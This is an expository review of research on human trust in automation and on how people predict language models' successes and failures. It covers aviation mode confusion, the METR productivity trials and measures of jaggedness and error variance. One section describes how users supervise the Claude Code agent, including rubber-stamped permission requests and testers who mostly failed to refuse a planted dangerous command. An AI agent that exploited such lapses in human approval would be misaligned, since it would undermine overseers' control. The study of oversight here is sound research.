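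Moray later argued that it can be sensible to check a machine rarely, because checking takes attention away from other work. That is fair in general but doesn't fit this experiment well. The participants with the changing system caught more faults and did no worse at tracking or fuel management, so the others gained nothing measurable by checking less. Workload does matter, though, since participants caught faults very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, whether or not the system's reliability changed. Lee and See add that later experiments found the same pattern with experienced pilots and with much rarer faults.

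People who are inclined to trust machines can still check them. Lee and See cite a study in which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman used a questionnaire to measure people's general tendency to trust automation. When the system's reliability was constant, the more trusting participants detected 53.4 per cent of its failures, while the less trusting ones detected only 18.7 per cent.

### What people know about failures in advance

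Explaining why a machine makes mistakes can raise people's trust in it without helping them predict how often it will be wrong. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance*, asked students to decide whether pictures of terrain contained a camouflaged soldier, with help from an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted it even when it was reliable. When the researchers explained that the aid searched for human-like shapes and could mistake shading for a person, students trusted it and relied on it more, even when its performance did not justify this. The explanation made the errors understandable, but the students were not told how common they were.

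Information has a similar effect on drivers. Jieun Lee describes a driving-simulator study by Kraus and colleagues (2019), in which an automated car sometimes asked the driver to take over. Trust grew as the car drove without trouble, dipped just after a request to take over, and then recovered. It also dipped and recovered after an unexpected malfunction, but it did not dip among drivers who had learned beforehand why the car might malfunction and what it would do then. Ratings of trust can't show whether these drivers had already allowed for the malfunction in their level of trust, which would be good calibration, or dismissed it because they had an explanation for it.

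Lee cites other driving studies with mixed results. In one, a detailed description of the system led drivers to trust it too much. In two others, drivers who had been warned about the system's limitations trusted it less at first. The content of the information evidently matters more than the amount.

People can also learn about failures by experiencing them. *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) describes an experiment in which 24 participants ran a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. During training, some participants encountered wrong diagnoses, while the others were only told that the aid could make mistakes. Those who had experienced failures looked up more of the relevant information before accepting a diagnosis, but still less than they should have. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, the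 participants who followed it had checked very little, though many others who checked too little still avoided the error.

Bahner and colleagues' training taught people to check diagnoses rather than predict when they would be wrong. A participant who looks up all the relevant information can catch a wrong diagnosis without knowing when to expect one. Experience of failures may therefore be most useful where operators can check and have time to do so.

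### Automation surprise

An automation surprise happens when a machine works as its designers intended but does something its operator didn't expect. Many surprises involve modes, which are settings that change how a machine responds to the same input. In mode confusion, the operator believes the machine is in one mode when it is in another.

*How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (Sarter and Woods, 1995) analyses the crash of an Airbus A320 just short of the runway at Bangalore on 14 February 1990, which killed 92 of the 146 people on board. The crew had expected the aircraft to be in SPEED mode, in which the computer adjusts the engines to hold the chosen speed while the aircraft follows its path down to the runway. The aircraft was actually in OPEN DESCENT mode, in which the engines go to idle and the aircraft keeps up its speed by lowering its nose and losing height.

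In Sarter and Woods's reconstruction, a pilot activated OPEN DESCENT unintentionally by selecting a lower altitude. The aircraft had come within about 200 feet of an altitude the crew had set earlier, which had put the automation into a mode for levelling off. Selecting a lower altitude in that mode activated OPEN DESCENT, but at most other times it would not have changed how the aircraft controlled its speed. The pilot may not have realised that the aircraft was so close to the earlier altitude, and so may have had no reason to expect a change of mode.

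The display did little to correct this. The names of the active modes appeared as short labels at the top of the flight display, where a pilot who expected no change might not look. The A320's thrust levers also stay still when the computer changes engine power, so the pilots could not see or feel them move back. The crew kept predicting the aircraft's behaviour from the mode they thought it was in, so they expected the engines to hold the speed. With the engines at idle, the aircraft could not hold both its speed and its path, and it sank below the path. One pilot noticed the problem about 10 seconds before impact, too late for the engines to regain enough power.

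The automation followed fixed rules, so someone who knew the rules and the aircraft's exact state could have predicted what it would do. But there were at least five ways to activate OPEN DESCENT, and in three of them the pilot did not select the mode. To predict the effect of one turn of a dial, the crew had to remember the right rule and know which mode the automation was already in. In the milk plant, by contrast, the pump had only an automatic and a manual mode, and the operator switched between them.

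### How automation removes practice

The crew at Bangalore could fly the aircraft by hand, but they needed to realise in time that they had to. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had already described why automation makes such moments harder to handle. She observed that designers who automate a process leave the operator to monitor the automatic system and to take over, or call someone more experienced, when it goes wrong. Taking over requires manual skill to steady the process and enough understanding to diagnose the fault.

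Operators learn how a process behaves by running it themselves. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators changed a plant's output smoothly with very few actions, while inexperienced ones overshot and had to correct themselves. Once automation does the routine work, operators lose this practice. They then have to take over mostly when something unusual has happened, which takes more skill than usual. The better the automation works, the less often operators see it fail, so operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training. Bainbridge also warned that the first automated plants benefited from operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would not have this experience.

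The loss of skill she described takes months or years, so short laboratory experiments can't test it properly. Parasuraman and colleagues found no lasting harm when people went back to manual control after 10 minutes of automation. But their participants had trouble monitoring the automated tasks even for 10 minutes. The researchers had built small irregularities into these tasks and asked participants to report any they had noticed. Participants reported 50 per cent of them in the tracking task, 40 per cent in the system-monitoring task and 25 per cent in the fuel-management task.

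Lee and See describe a later experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy that suggests a partial remedy. In a flight simulation, an automated system monitored the engines while participants did other tasks. Some participants took over the monitoring for 10 minutes partway through and then handed it back. Afterwards, they were substantially better at detecting the system's failures than participants who never took over.

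### When operators learned to predict

The machines that people learned to predict had several features in common. Experiments give some evidence that each feature matters, but none varied them all together, so they don't show that each is essential.

Lee and Moray's participants could learn to work around a persistent fault because it stayed the same from one trial to the next. A brief fault gave them less to learn, and their lower trust was no longer warranted after the repair.

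Sarter and Woods (1994) tested 20 airline pilots in a simulator on their use of a flight management system, the computer that guides an airliner along its route. The pilots handled standard tasks well. Most of their difficulties came from losing track of the active mode and from gaps in their knowledge of how the system worked, especially in unusual situations that left them little time. They were trained professionals who flew with the system regularly, but that experience had taught them only its common modes.

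How many repetitions an operator needs to identify a fault depends on how large the fault is compared with the normal variation around it. In Jieun Lee's replication, participants completed at least eight training sessions, and 9.7 on average, and could not start the experiment until they had kept their performance above 80 per cent for four runs in a row. This was enough practice to run the plant well, but not to identify small errors in the pump.

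**Visible outcomes.** Lee also varied the accuracy of the display that showed the pump's rate. Random errors in the display lowered overall trust from 83.0 to 74.9, while the pump's own errors made no reliable difference. Operators use the display to compare the rate they set with the rate they got. When the display is unreliable, they can't tell whether it or the pump is wrong, and practice doesn't make either easier to predict.

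Information about a system can substitute for experience with it, but it can also mislead. In an experiment by Victor Riley that Lee and See cite, people kept relying on faulty automation if they had known about the fault beforehand. Bliss, Dunn and Fuller found that people respond to warnings more slowly after encountering false alarms, but that a rumour that understated how often false alarms occurred cancelled this effect.

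## How people judge where a language model will succeed or fail

Operators in the milk plant learned about a pump by watching that same pump. But a language model can attempt so many kinds of task that most users try only a few before deciding whether to trust it with others. A business owner who has seen a model summarise meeting notes well has to guess whether it can also answer customers' emails. The guess depends on how closely related the owner thinks the two tasks are, but the model's performance on them may not be related in the way the owner expects.

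### From one answer to the next question

Vafa and colleagues call the rule behind such guesses the human generalization function. It describes how strongly a person who has seen a model's answer to one question will believe that the model can answer another correctly.

Researchers ran an online survey to measure how seeing a language model's answer to one question changes people's expectations about another. Each respondent first estimated how likely a model was to get a particular question right, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two collections used to test language models, and covered subjects from law and chemistry to logic puzzles. Each respondent judged 15 pairs of questions, and the survey gathered 18,972 judgements.

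Most randomly chosen pairs of questions changed nobody's beliefs about the model. For example, people who learn that a model correctly answered a question about a sitcom don't revise their view of its arithmetic. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small, older language model, to pick out pairs more likely to change beliefs, and retrained it after each stage of the survey. The final data contain many more related pairs than a random sample would, so they don't show how often beliefs change in ordinary use.

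BERT could also predict which new pairs would change people's beliefs. The score is how often a method ranks a pair that changed beliefs above one that didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. BERT scored 0.81, while a formula that used only whether the model being judged had got the first question right scored 0.60. This suggests that people's generalizations follow a consistent pattern that depends on the content of the questions. GPT-4, OpenAI's most capable model at the time, scored only 0.64 after seeing ten examples.

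Wrong answers affect people's beliefs about a model more than right ones. Across 10,000 random pairs, BERT's average predicted probability of a change in belief was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one. This may be partly because people consider how difficult the questions are. If a model answers a basic question about colour correctly, people are unlikely to change their view of whether it can answer a hard chemistry question, but they are more likely to if it gets the colour question wrong. One respondent explained a change of mind by saying "The LLM had a problem with an easy question". A student who fails an easy question will usually fail harder ones too, but a language model doesn't learn subjects in the order that students do, so it may still answer the harder ones correctly.

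In a smaller survey, Vafa and colleagues tested whether people are better at predicting other people than language models. Respondents judged answers to school chemistry questions and logic puzzles without knowing whether a person or a language model had written them. People were more likely to get the next question right when respondents were more confident that they would. For language models, the connection between confidence and success was less clear. This suggests that people apply a rule to language models that works better for human beings, but the evidence is weak because the survey covered only two kinds of question and used answers from only 15 people.

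### How a better model can do worse

Testers usually compare models on a fixed set of questions. On such a test, a model that correctly answers every question another model does can't score lower. Vafa and colleagues prove that it can score lower when people choose which questions to give each model.

Suppose model A correctly answers every question that model B does but still gets at least one wrong, and that B gets at least one right. If someone tests A only on a question it gets wrong and B only on a question it gets right, A's accuracy is 0 per cent and B's is 100 per cent.

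Nobody would deliberately choose this way, and the proof shows only that such a reversal is possible. The paper also gives an example in which a reasonable guess causes one. Two models answer every arithmetic question correctly, and the weaker one can do nothing else. The stronger one can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn first. A user who tries both correctly concludes that the weaker model is good only for arithmetic, but wrongly concludes that the stronger one can do all mathematics.

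Suppose the user has 100 questions of each kind. The user gives the weaker model 100 questions, and it gets them all right. The user gives the stronger model 300, and it gets 200 right, an accuracy of 67 per cent. Whether the user is worse off with the stronger model depends on how much harm an error does. If accepting a wrong answer does no harm, the stronger model is worth twice as much as the weaker one. If each wrong answer cancels out one correct answer, the two are worth the same. If each cancels out nine, the user gains 100 from the weaker model but loses 700 with the stronger one. A user who knew about the stronger model's gap in single-variable calculus would have withheld those questions and gained 200, however much harm an error does.

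### What people expected of eight models

Vafa and colleagues then looked for this effect in eight real models. They used BERT to estimate what people would believe about each model after seeing one of its answers, and compared these beliefs with whether the model got the next question right. When a person gives the model a probability *b* of being right, the question scores *b* if the model is right and α(1 − *b*) if it is wrong. As before, α is the penalty for an accepted error and sets the confidence threshold. They divided the total score by the highest possible total, so a perfect match between beliefs and results would score 1.

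These are the scores for five of the eight models:

| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 95% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 0.494 | 0.396 | 0.390 | 0.388 |
| Alpaca (7 billion parameters) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

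At a 50 per cent threshold, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best of the eight models and Alpaca matched them worst. At 99 per cent, the order reversed. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, which is most harmful when mistakes have serious consequences. In one example, people who saw the largest Llama 2 model work out an economic quantity became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but the model got the arithmetic question wrong.

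The evidence that GPT-4 came last at a 99 per cent threshold is weaker than the evidence that it led at 50 per cent. At 99 per cent, the score depends almost entirely on what people believe about questions the model gets wrong. GPT-4's score of 0.379 implies that people would have given it a little over a 60 per cent chance of answering those questions correctly. But all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392, so people were almost equally overconfident about every model's errors. The researchers estimated each score from 500 sampled pairs of questions, and the most accurate models had the fewest errors to measure. A second scoring method also put GPT-4 last at 99 per cent, but it used the same kind of estimated beliefs.

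Some of this effect would occur with any model that is right more often, because people who see it succeed raise their estimates and are then more confident when it fails. In addition, the score measures beliefs rather than decisions. Overconfidence does harm only when it leads someone to rely on the model for a question it gets wrong, and an average score doesn't show how often that happens.

The survey's respondents judged an unnamed system after seeing a single answer, whereas real users know a product's reputation and may have seen hundreds of its answers. The models also date from 2023, and newer ones make far fewer mistakes on questions like these, so their scores could be quite different.

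### Learning from more answers

In laboratory experiments reported in *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024), participants predicted ChatGPT's performance on mathematics tasks. Its performance had no correlation with how hard people find the tasks, but participants still relied heavily on human difficulty to predict it, even after observing many results. This could lead them to use the AI too much or too little. They overused it less when the researchers made the AI seem less like a person.

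An earlier experiment, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), similarly found that participants expected an AI agent's different abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence against this.

Researchers call an AI system's ability "jagged" when the system fails at tasks people find easy but succeeds at tasks they find hard. If people judge these systems by human standards, a mistake on an easy task should reduce their confidence more than a mistake on a hard one. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), Anthis, Cha and colleagues tested this with 577 American adults.

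Participants watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams. The simplest had three boxes in a row, and the most complex had seven boxes and a feature such as a fork. The researchers made the tool fail on one, three or five of the diagrams, either the simplest or the most complex. Before seeing each result, participants guessed whether the tool would succeed and earned $0.10 if they were right. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where each success would earn them $0.50. The price was random, as in *PRISM-X*, so participants had no reason to misstate what the tool was worth to them.

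The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. The chance to use the tool would be worth $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25, respectively, to a participant who expected it to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration and who cared only about average winnings. That value fell by 20 cents from one error to five, but bids fell by only 6 cents. Bids may have started low because participants disliked risk or doubted they could write good instructions for the tool, which they had to do themselves, but these reasons don't fully explain why bids fell so little.

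Errors on easy diagrams did not reduce bids significantly more than errors on hard ones. The averages were $0.23 and $0.25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers had planned the experiment to detect a difference of about 5 cents, so it could have missed a smaller one. Participants' ratings of how much AI would help them did fall significantly more after errors on easy diagrams. Among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who saw five errors on easy diagrams also bid less than those who saw five on hard diagrams. The researchers found this pattern in an exploratory analysis, so it needs a separate test.

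The average bid also doesn't show whether participants learned where the tool fails. Someone who noticed that it failed on simple diagrams should bid less for those and more for complex ones, but these changes could cancel out and leave the average the same.

To explain the result, Anthis and colleagues distinguish two properties of a system's "frontier", the boundary between what it can and cannot do. Alignment, in their sense, is how well the frontier matches what users expected beforehand. Clarity is how certain users are about where the frontier is. A calculator's frontier is very clear to people, even though it is nothing like a person's. They know that calculators are excellent at arithmetic and useless for conversation, so they rely on them without hesitation. In the experiment, errors on easy diagrams went against expectations, but participants could notice them as easily as errors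 on hard diagrams.

The researchers have not yet tested this explanation, because they did not vary how clear the pattern was. They propose hiding the pattern, for example by having the tool fail when a label contains an unusual character, and expect this to reduce reliance more than an unexpected but obvious pattern would. They also made the pattern unusually easy to spot by showing the diagrams in increasing or decreasing order of complexity. Users of a real product don't encounter its failures in order of difficulty. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments, difficulty for humans did not predict ChatGPT's performance, so participants who stopped relying on it may have had no obvious pattern to use instead.

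### Whether experience corrects the mistake

Regular users of AI have far more chances to learn than people in a short experiment, but regular use does not always make expectations more accurate. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,237 American adults using 24 simple tasks, such as naming ten Olympic medallists. Some participants predicted how long the tasks would take with and without AI. Others did the tasks, either alone or with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

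On average, people accurately predicted how long the tasks would take without AI, but with AI the tasks took almost a minute longer than they had predicted. People who used AI often were no more accurate than those who rarely did. On a logic exercise, participants expected AI to save them more than two minutes, but it made them almost two minutes slower, partly because they had to make sense of its long answers. Participants also reported less mental effort when they used AI, and Yu and colleagues suggest that people may mistake this for saving time.

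Professional software developers made a similar mistake about their own work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In early 2025, 16 developers completed 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for five years on average, and the researchers decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The developers predicted beforehand that AI would reduce the time they needed by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20 per cent. Tasks actually took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed.

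The developers were reasonably good at telling long tasks from short ones. Becker and colleagues found a correlation of 0.64 between predicted and actual times for tasks with AI, and 0.59 for tasks without it. But the developers were wrong about whether AI made them faster or slower, and experts did no better. Economists predicted that AI would reduce the time by 39 per cent, and machine-learning researchers predicted 38 per cent.

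Developers could have worked without AI on the tasks that allowed it if they had known when it would slow them down. The researchers list five likely causes of the slowdown, including overoptimism about AI, the developers' deep knowledge of their projects, and the unreliability of the AI's suggestions. The developers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of those suggestions. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, so they may have accepted a loss of speed in exchange.

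Most of the developers already had tens or hundreds of hours of experience with language models. They showed no clear improvement during their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, the AI code editor that most of them used. One likely reason is that developers do each task only once, either with AI or without it, so they can see whether the code works but never find out how long it would have taken the other way.

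The slowdown finding is now out of date. In a February update on a second trial, METR (2026) estimated that in late 2025 AI cut task times by 18 per cent for developers from the first trial and by 4 per cent for new recruits. Both estimates were consistent with no effect, but METR believed the true gains were larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which developers expected AI to help most, so it couldn't test whether those expectations were right.

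TFD (2026) reanalysed the second trial in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated that AI reduced the time tasks took by 6 per cent overall, but by 12 per cent on tasks for which developers had predicted a substantial saving. If this is right, developers had some sense of where AI would help, even if they misjudged how much.

In May, METR (2026) published a survey of 349 technical workers. The median respondent said that AI made their work three times as fast, and respondents with more experience of AI tools reported larger gains in the value of their work. METR's own staff, who knew about the mistake in the first trial, reported the smallest gains in value. Experienced users may benefit more, or they may overestimate their gains more, and the survey can't show which. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed very large gains. It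 could examine public work by two of them, and judged that both had overstated the added value.

All of this evidence is about how much people gain from AI, not whether a particular output is correct. A developer might be good at spotting bad code and still overestimate how much time AI saves.

### How experienced users supervise coding agents

Claude Code is a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Until August 2026, it asked for permission before each action by default, though users could let it proceed without asking. Anthropic has recorded how often people approve its actions or interrupt it, which gives some evidence of how they supervise an agent in real work.

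According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40 per cent. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with about 10 sessions. (A turn is the period from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the agent's work, stepping in when necessary.

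This may mean that users learn when the agent is likely to go wrong, but there are other explanations. Anthropic points out that experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings encourage new users to approve each action. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it before they reached 750 sessions. Users also interrupted for different reasons. The most common, at 32 per cent of interruptions, was to provide missing technical information or corrections. In another 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent users had enough help to continue on their own.

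In August, Anthropic announced that an automatic safety check would replace most of Claude Code's permission requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of these requests but rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposed. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users click through requests without reading them, but it had an interest in this conclusion because it was promoting the replacement.

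An approval rate can't show whether users approve the right actions. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, and a careful user would refuse 30 of them. Someone who refuses exactly those 30 and someone who refuses 30 at random both approve 97 per cent, but the second person will on average stop only about one of the actions that should have been refused.

Researchers can distinguish these users only if they know which requests were bad. In a study for Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests. Only 143 of them (13.6 per cent) refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more other requests. This decline resembles the lapse in monitoring in the flight simulation. But the testers may have been less careful than usual, because they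 were not working on their own projects and had nothing of their own to lose.

Approvals would be a poor measure of how well users predict an agent, even if researchers knew the right answer to every request. A user who approves a command has already seen it, so they don't have to predict what the agent will do next. They may also approve a doubtful command because it is easy to undo, or reject a plan that would have worked because they prefer another one. Interruptions are just as ambiguous unless researchers know how often the agent went wrong and no one stopped it.

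## Why a model's failures are hard to anticipate

People misjudge language models partly because they expect the models to fail as a person would. Correcting that expectation would only partly solve the problem, because models are also inconsistent. A model can fail at one task and succeed at another that looks almost the same, and it can answer the same question correctly one time and incorrectly another.

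### Easy for people, hard for models

*Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) tested whether models fail where people expect them to. The researchers compared small early models with larger later ones in three families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the open-source BLOOM. The models answered thousands of questions involving arithmetic, anagrams, geography, science and rearranging information, such as putting a list in alphabetical order. The researchers ranked the questions by how difficult people think they are.

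AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, a press release about the study, says that models tended to do worse on tasks people consider hard. But they also made mistakes on the simplest tasks, so there was no "safe zone" in which a user could accept every answer unchecked. Newer models had improved mainly on hard tasks, which widened the mismatch between their performance and what people expect.

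The later models were also more likely to answer wrongly where earlier ones would have avoided the question. Users can see when a model declines to answer but may not notice when an answer is wrong, so they had less feedback about where the models fail. According to Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don’t have all the answers*, volunteers who checked the models' answers typically accepted 10 to 40 per cent of the wrong ones. They often made this mistake on tasks they recognised as difficult, even though they could choose "I'm not sure".

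The study is limited to models from 2023, up to GPT-4. Outside experts quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024) also noted that the volunteers were not specialists, and that few people use language models for anagrams or addition, which are unusually hard for them. One expert found that o1-preview, an early reasoning model (one that writes out intermediate working before it answers), did much better on the examples GPT-4 had failed. Zhou and colleagues then collected new examples from o1-preview and three other models. When they gave o1-preview a jumble of 19 letters, it found "electroluminescence", but it turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". They picked these examples to show that such failures still happened, so the examples don't show how common the failures are.

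Language models read text in fragments that often contain several letters, which helps explain why they struggle with anagrams. Familiar text can also mislead them. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) tests reasoning models on well-known puzzles that researchers had made trivial. A river-crossing puzzle, for instance, becomes trivial if the boat can carry everything at once. The models solved the original puzzles well but tended to fail the easy versions, partly because they had memorised the originals. Few people would expect this, because people usually find a simplified puzzle easier.

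Later tests give mixed evidence on how well a question's difficulty for people predicts a model's mistakes. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, mid-2026) reported results on 339 mathematics questions from South Korea's national university entrance exam. Results from hundreds of thousands of candidates showed how many students had got each question wrong. When models could reason at length, the students' error rate accounted for only 18 per cent of the variation in the models' average accuracy from question to question. Reasoning sometimes made performance worse on easier questions. Of 204 questions that fewer than 60 per cent of students got wrong, Qwen3-VL-32B failed 11 when it reasoned, though it usually got those 11 right without reasoning.

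Human difficulty was a much better guide to model failures in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), which compared 142 people with 46 language models on everyday reasoning about causes. People got 71 per cent of the questions right, and the categories that were hard for them were largely hard for the models too, with a correlation of 0.89. The agreement was only moderate for particular wordings within a category. A user's sense of difficulty may therefore predict a model's failures well in one subject and badly in another, without the user being able to tell which.

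The largest recent gap between people and models comes from a visual test. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on tasks such as tracing a tangled rope in a photograph or counting separate patches of grassland. Three people averaged 96.1 per cent on the 85 questions. GPT-5.5, the best of the models tested in July 2026, scored 10.6 per cent, and Claude Fable 5, then at the top of most reasoning and coding rankings, scored 3.5 per cent. Coding agents that could write their own image-analysis programs scored between 24.7 and 50.6 per cent.

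Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to a lack of active observation, which means returning to an image repeatedly to form and test guesses about it, as people do. They designed the tasks around this suspected weakness, so the scores are weak evidence about visual work in general, and newer models may do better. But someone who knew only how well Claude Fable 5 wrote software would not have guessed that it couldn't follow a rope.

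### Measuring jaggedness

In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind propose a way to measure how uneven a model's abilities are. For each task, they calculate how far the model's score is above or below the human average, in units of the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores are spread. They cap the result at a limit such as 3 so that one extraordinary score doesn't dominate. The list of results is the model's jaggedness profile, and the standard deviation of that list is its jaggedness index. The index is zero if all the results in the list are the same.

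They illustrate the method with AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles:

| Model | Mathematics | Visual puzzles | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, the index is half the distance between the scores. The newer model improved on both tasks, but more on the puzzles, so its profile became smoother.

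This example only illustrates the arithmetic, and Morris and colleagues leave measuring real models to future research. The index also depends on the tests. A model with perfect marks on both of these would score about 2.50 for mathematics and 1.57 for puzzles, giving an index of 0.47 despite making no mistakes. Users also can't work out from the index which tasks to avoid, because a model that was strong at puzzles and weak at mathematics could have the same index as one with the opposite profile. The profile would be more useful for that, and Morris and colleagues suggest showing it to users and comparing it with the strengths and weaknesses that users perceive.

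### How a good average can mislead

Even a detailed profile averages over many tasks of one kind, and a model's accuracy can vary widely among them. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Gans (2026) offers a theory of how this variation affects users who can't tell which tasks the model does poorly.

Gans places tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI system knows the correct answers at points scattered randomly along the line, and for any task between two known points it estimates the answer by drawing a straight line from one to the other. The true answers follow a random path called Brownian motion, in which the answers to two tasks tend to differ more the further apart the tasks are. For a task at distance *d* from one end of a gap of length *X*, the expected squared error is

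*d*(*X* − *d*)/*X*.

This is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them. Its average over a gap of length *X* is *X*/6, so longer gaps are less reliable.

Gans compares the known points to the pylons of a bridge. Suppose spans of 2 and 8 metres alternate. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80 per cent of the distance on the long spans, so the span underfoot averages 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. A person who can tolerate an average of 6 metres would accept the bridge based on the first figure but should refuse it based on the second. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. When the known points are random, as in the theory, the gap around a randomly chosen task is on average twice as long as the average gap.

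Suppose a user gains 1 from a perfect answer, the gain falls in proportion to the squared error, and the user breaks even on a 6-metre span. Tasks on short spans then bring an average gain of 0.67, and tasks on long spans bring an average loss of 0.33. A user who relies on the system for every task loses about 0.13 per task. A user who can see the spans and relies on the system only for short ones gains about 0.13 per task, counting tasks done another way as zero. Gans proves that a user who can see the system's reliability on each task always expects some gain from it, however poor its average reliability.

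Doubling the number of pylons would shorten the spans to 1 metre and 4 metres. The system would be more accurate, but the user would still spend 80 per cent of the distance on the long spans. Gans argues that this is why surprising failures persist while average scores improve. In this example, though, spans of both lengths would be short enough for a user who can tolerate 6 metres. The unevenness would matter again only if the user took on work that needed greater accuracy.

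The theory has no data behind it, and the inspection paradox makes an average misleading only if testers give every gap equal weight. A test that sampled tasks as users do would find the correct figure of 6.8 metres. The bias could even be in the opposite direction, because people may mostly ask about common subjects, which models have plenty of training text on. Gans accepts that the same system can look better or worse depending on which tasks a test samples. But even a correct average wouldn't show users where the long spans are. Gans also shows that users are slow to learn where they are from experience when tasks differ in many ways or when reliability changes abruptly between similar tasks.

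### Mistakes that repeat and mistakes that vary

A language model may give a different answer each time someone asks the same question. The software usually picks each fragment of text partly at random, according to the probabilities the model computes, and a different fragment early on can change everything after it.

Differences between a model's answers to the same prompt are often harmless. *Are LLMs reliable?* (2025) describes a test in which models wrote clinical notes several times from the same prompt. Depending on the model, the share of notes that repeated exactly ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, but every model's notes were more than 96 per cent consistent in meaning.

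Variation is a problem when it decides whether the answer is right. Suppose a user asks two models for the price of an order ten times each, and the correct price is 120:

| Model | Ten answers | Average answer | Bias squared | Variance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 110 every time | 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| B | 110 five times and 130 five times, in random order | 120 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

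Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is the average squared distance between the model's answers and their own average. The average squared error is the bias squared plus the variance. Both models here have the same average squared error.

A user who checks a few of model A's answers can learn to add 10, just as operators in the milk plant could correct for a pump with a constant error. A user who checks model B's answers can learn that the next one will be wrong by 10, but not whether it will be too high or too low, however many they check.

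Variable errors are easier to catch than repeated ones, because a user can find them by asking the same question again. Model B will soon contradict itself, and the average of many answers will be close to 120. Model A gives the same wrong answer ten times, which could persuade a user that it is right. Asking again can therefore replace predicting errors only when the errors vary.

A repeated error helps a user predict a model only if it carries over to other questions. If model A always priced one order 10 too low and the next 30 too high, a user who asked about each order once would find model A as hard to predict as model B.

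In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) include this kind of consistency among twelve measures of how dependable an agent is. They run each task several times and score it (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. A task scores 0 if the agent succeeds half the time and 0.64 if it succeeds nine times out of ten. It scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, because in either case the user knows what to expect. Across 15 models released over two years, they found that overall reliability, which also covers coping with faulty tools, for example, had improved much less than accuracy.

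### Long reasoning and inconsistent errors

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured the share of models' error that comes from variance, which they call error-incoherence. It would be 0 for a model that gives the same wrong answer every time and 1 for a model whose errors scatter randomly around the right answer. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 runs per question. On the multiple-choice tests they also changed the worked examples in the prompt from run to run, so part of the variance on those tests comes from the input.

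The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty could explain this. To account for that, the researchers compared runs on the same question. Runs with more reasoning than usual for that question were more inconsistent than runs with less, even though they were about as accurate.

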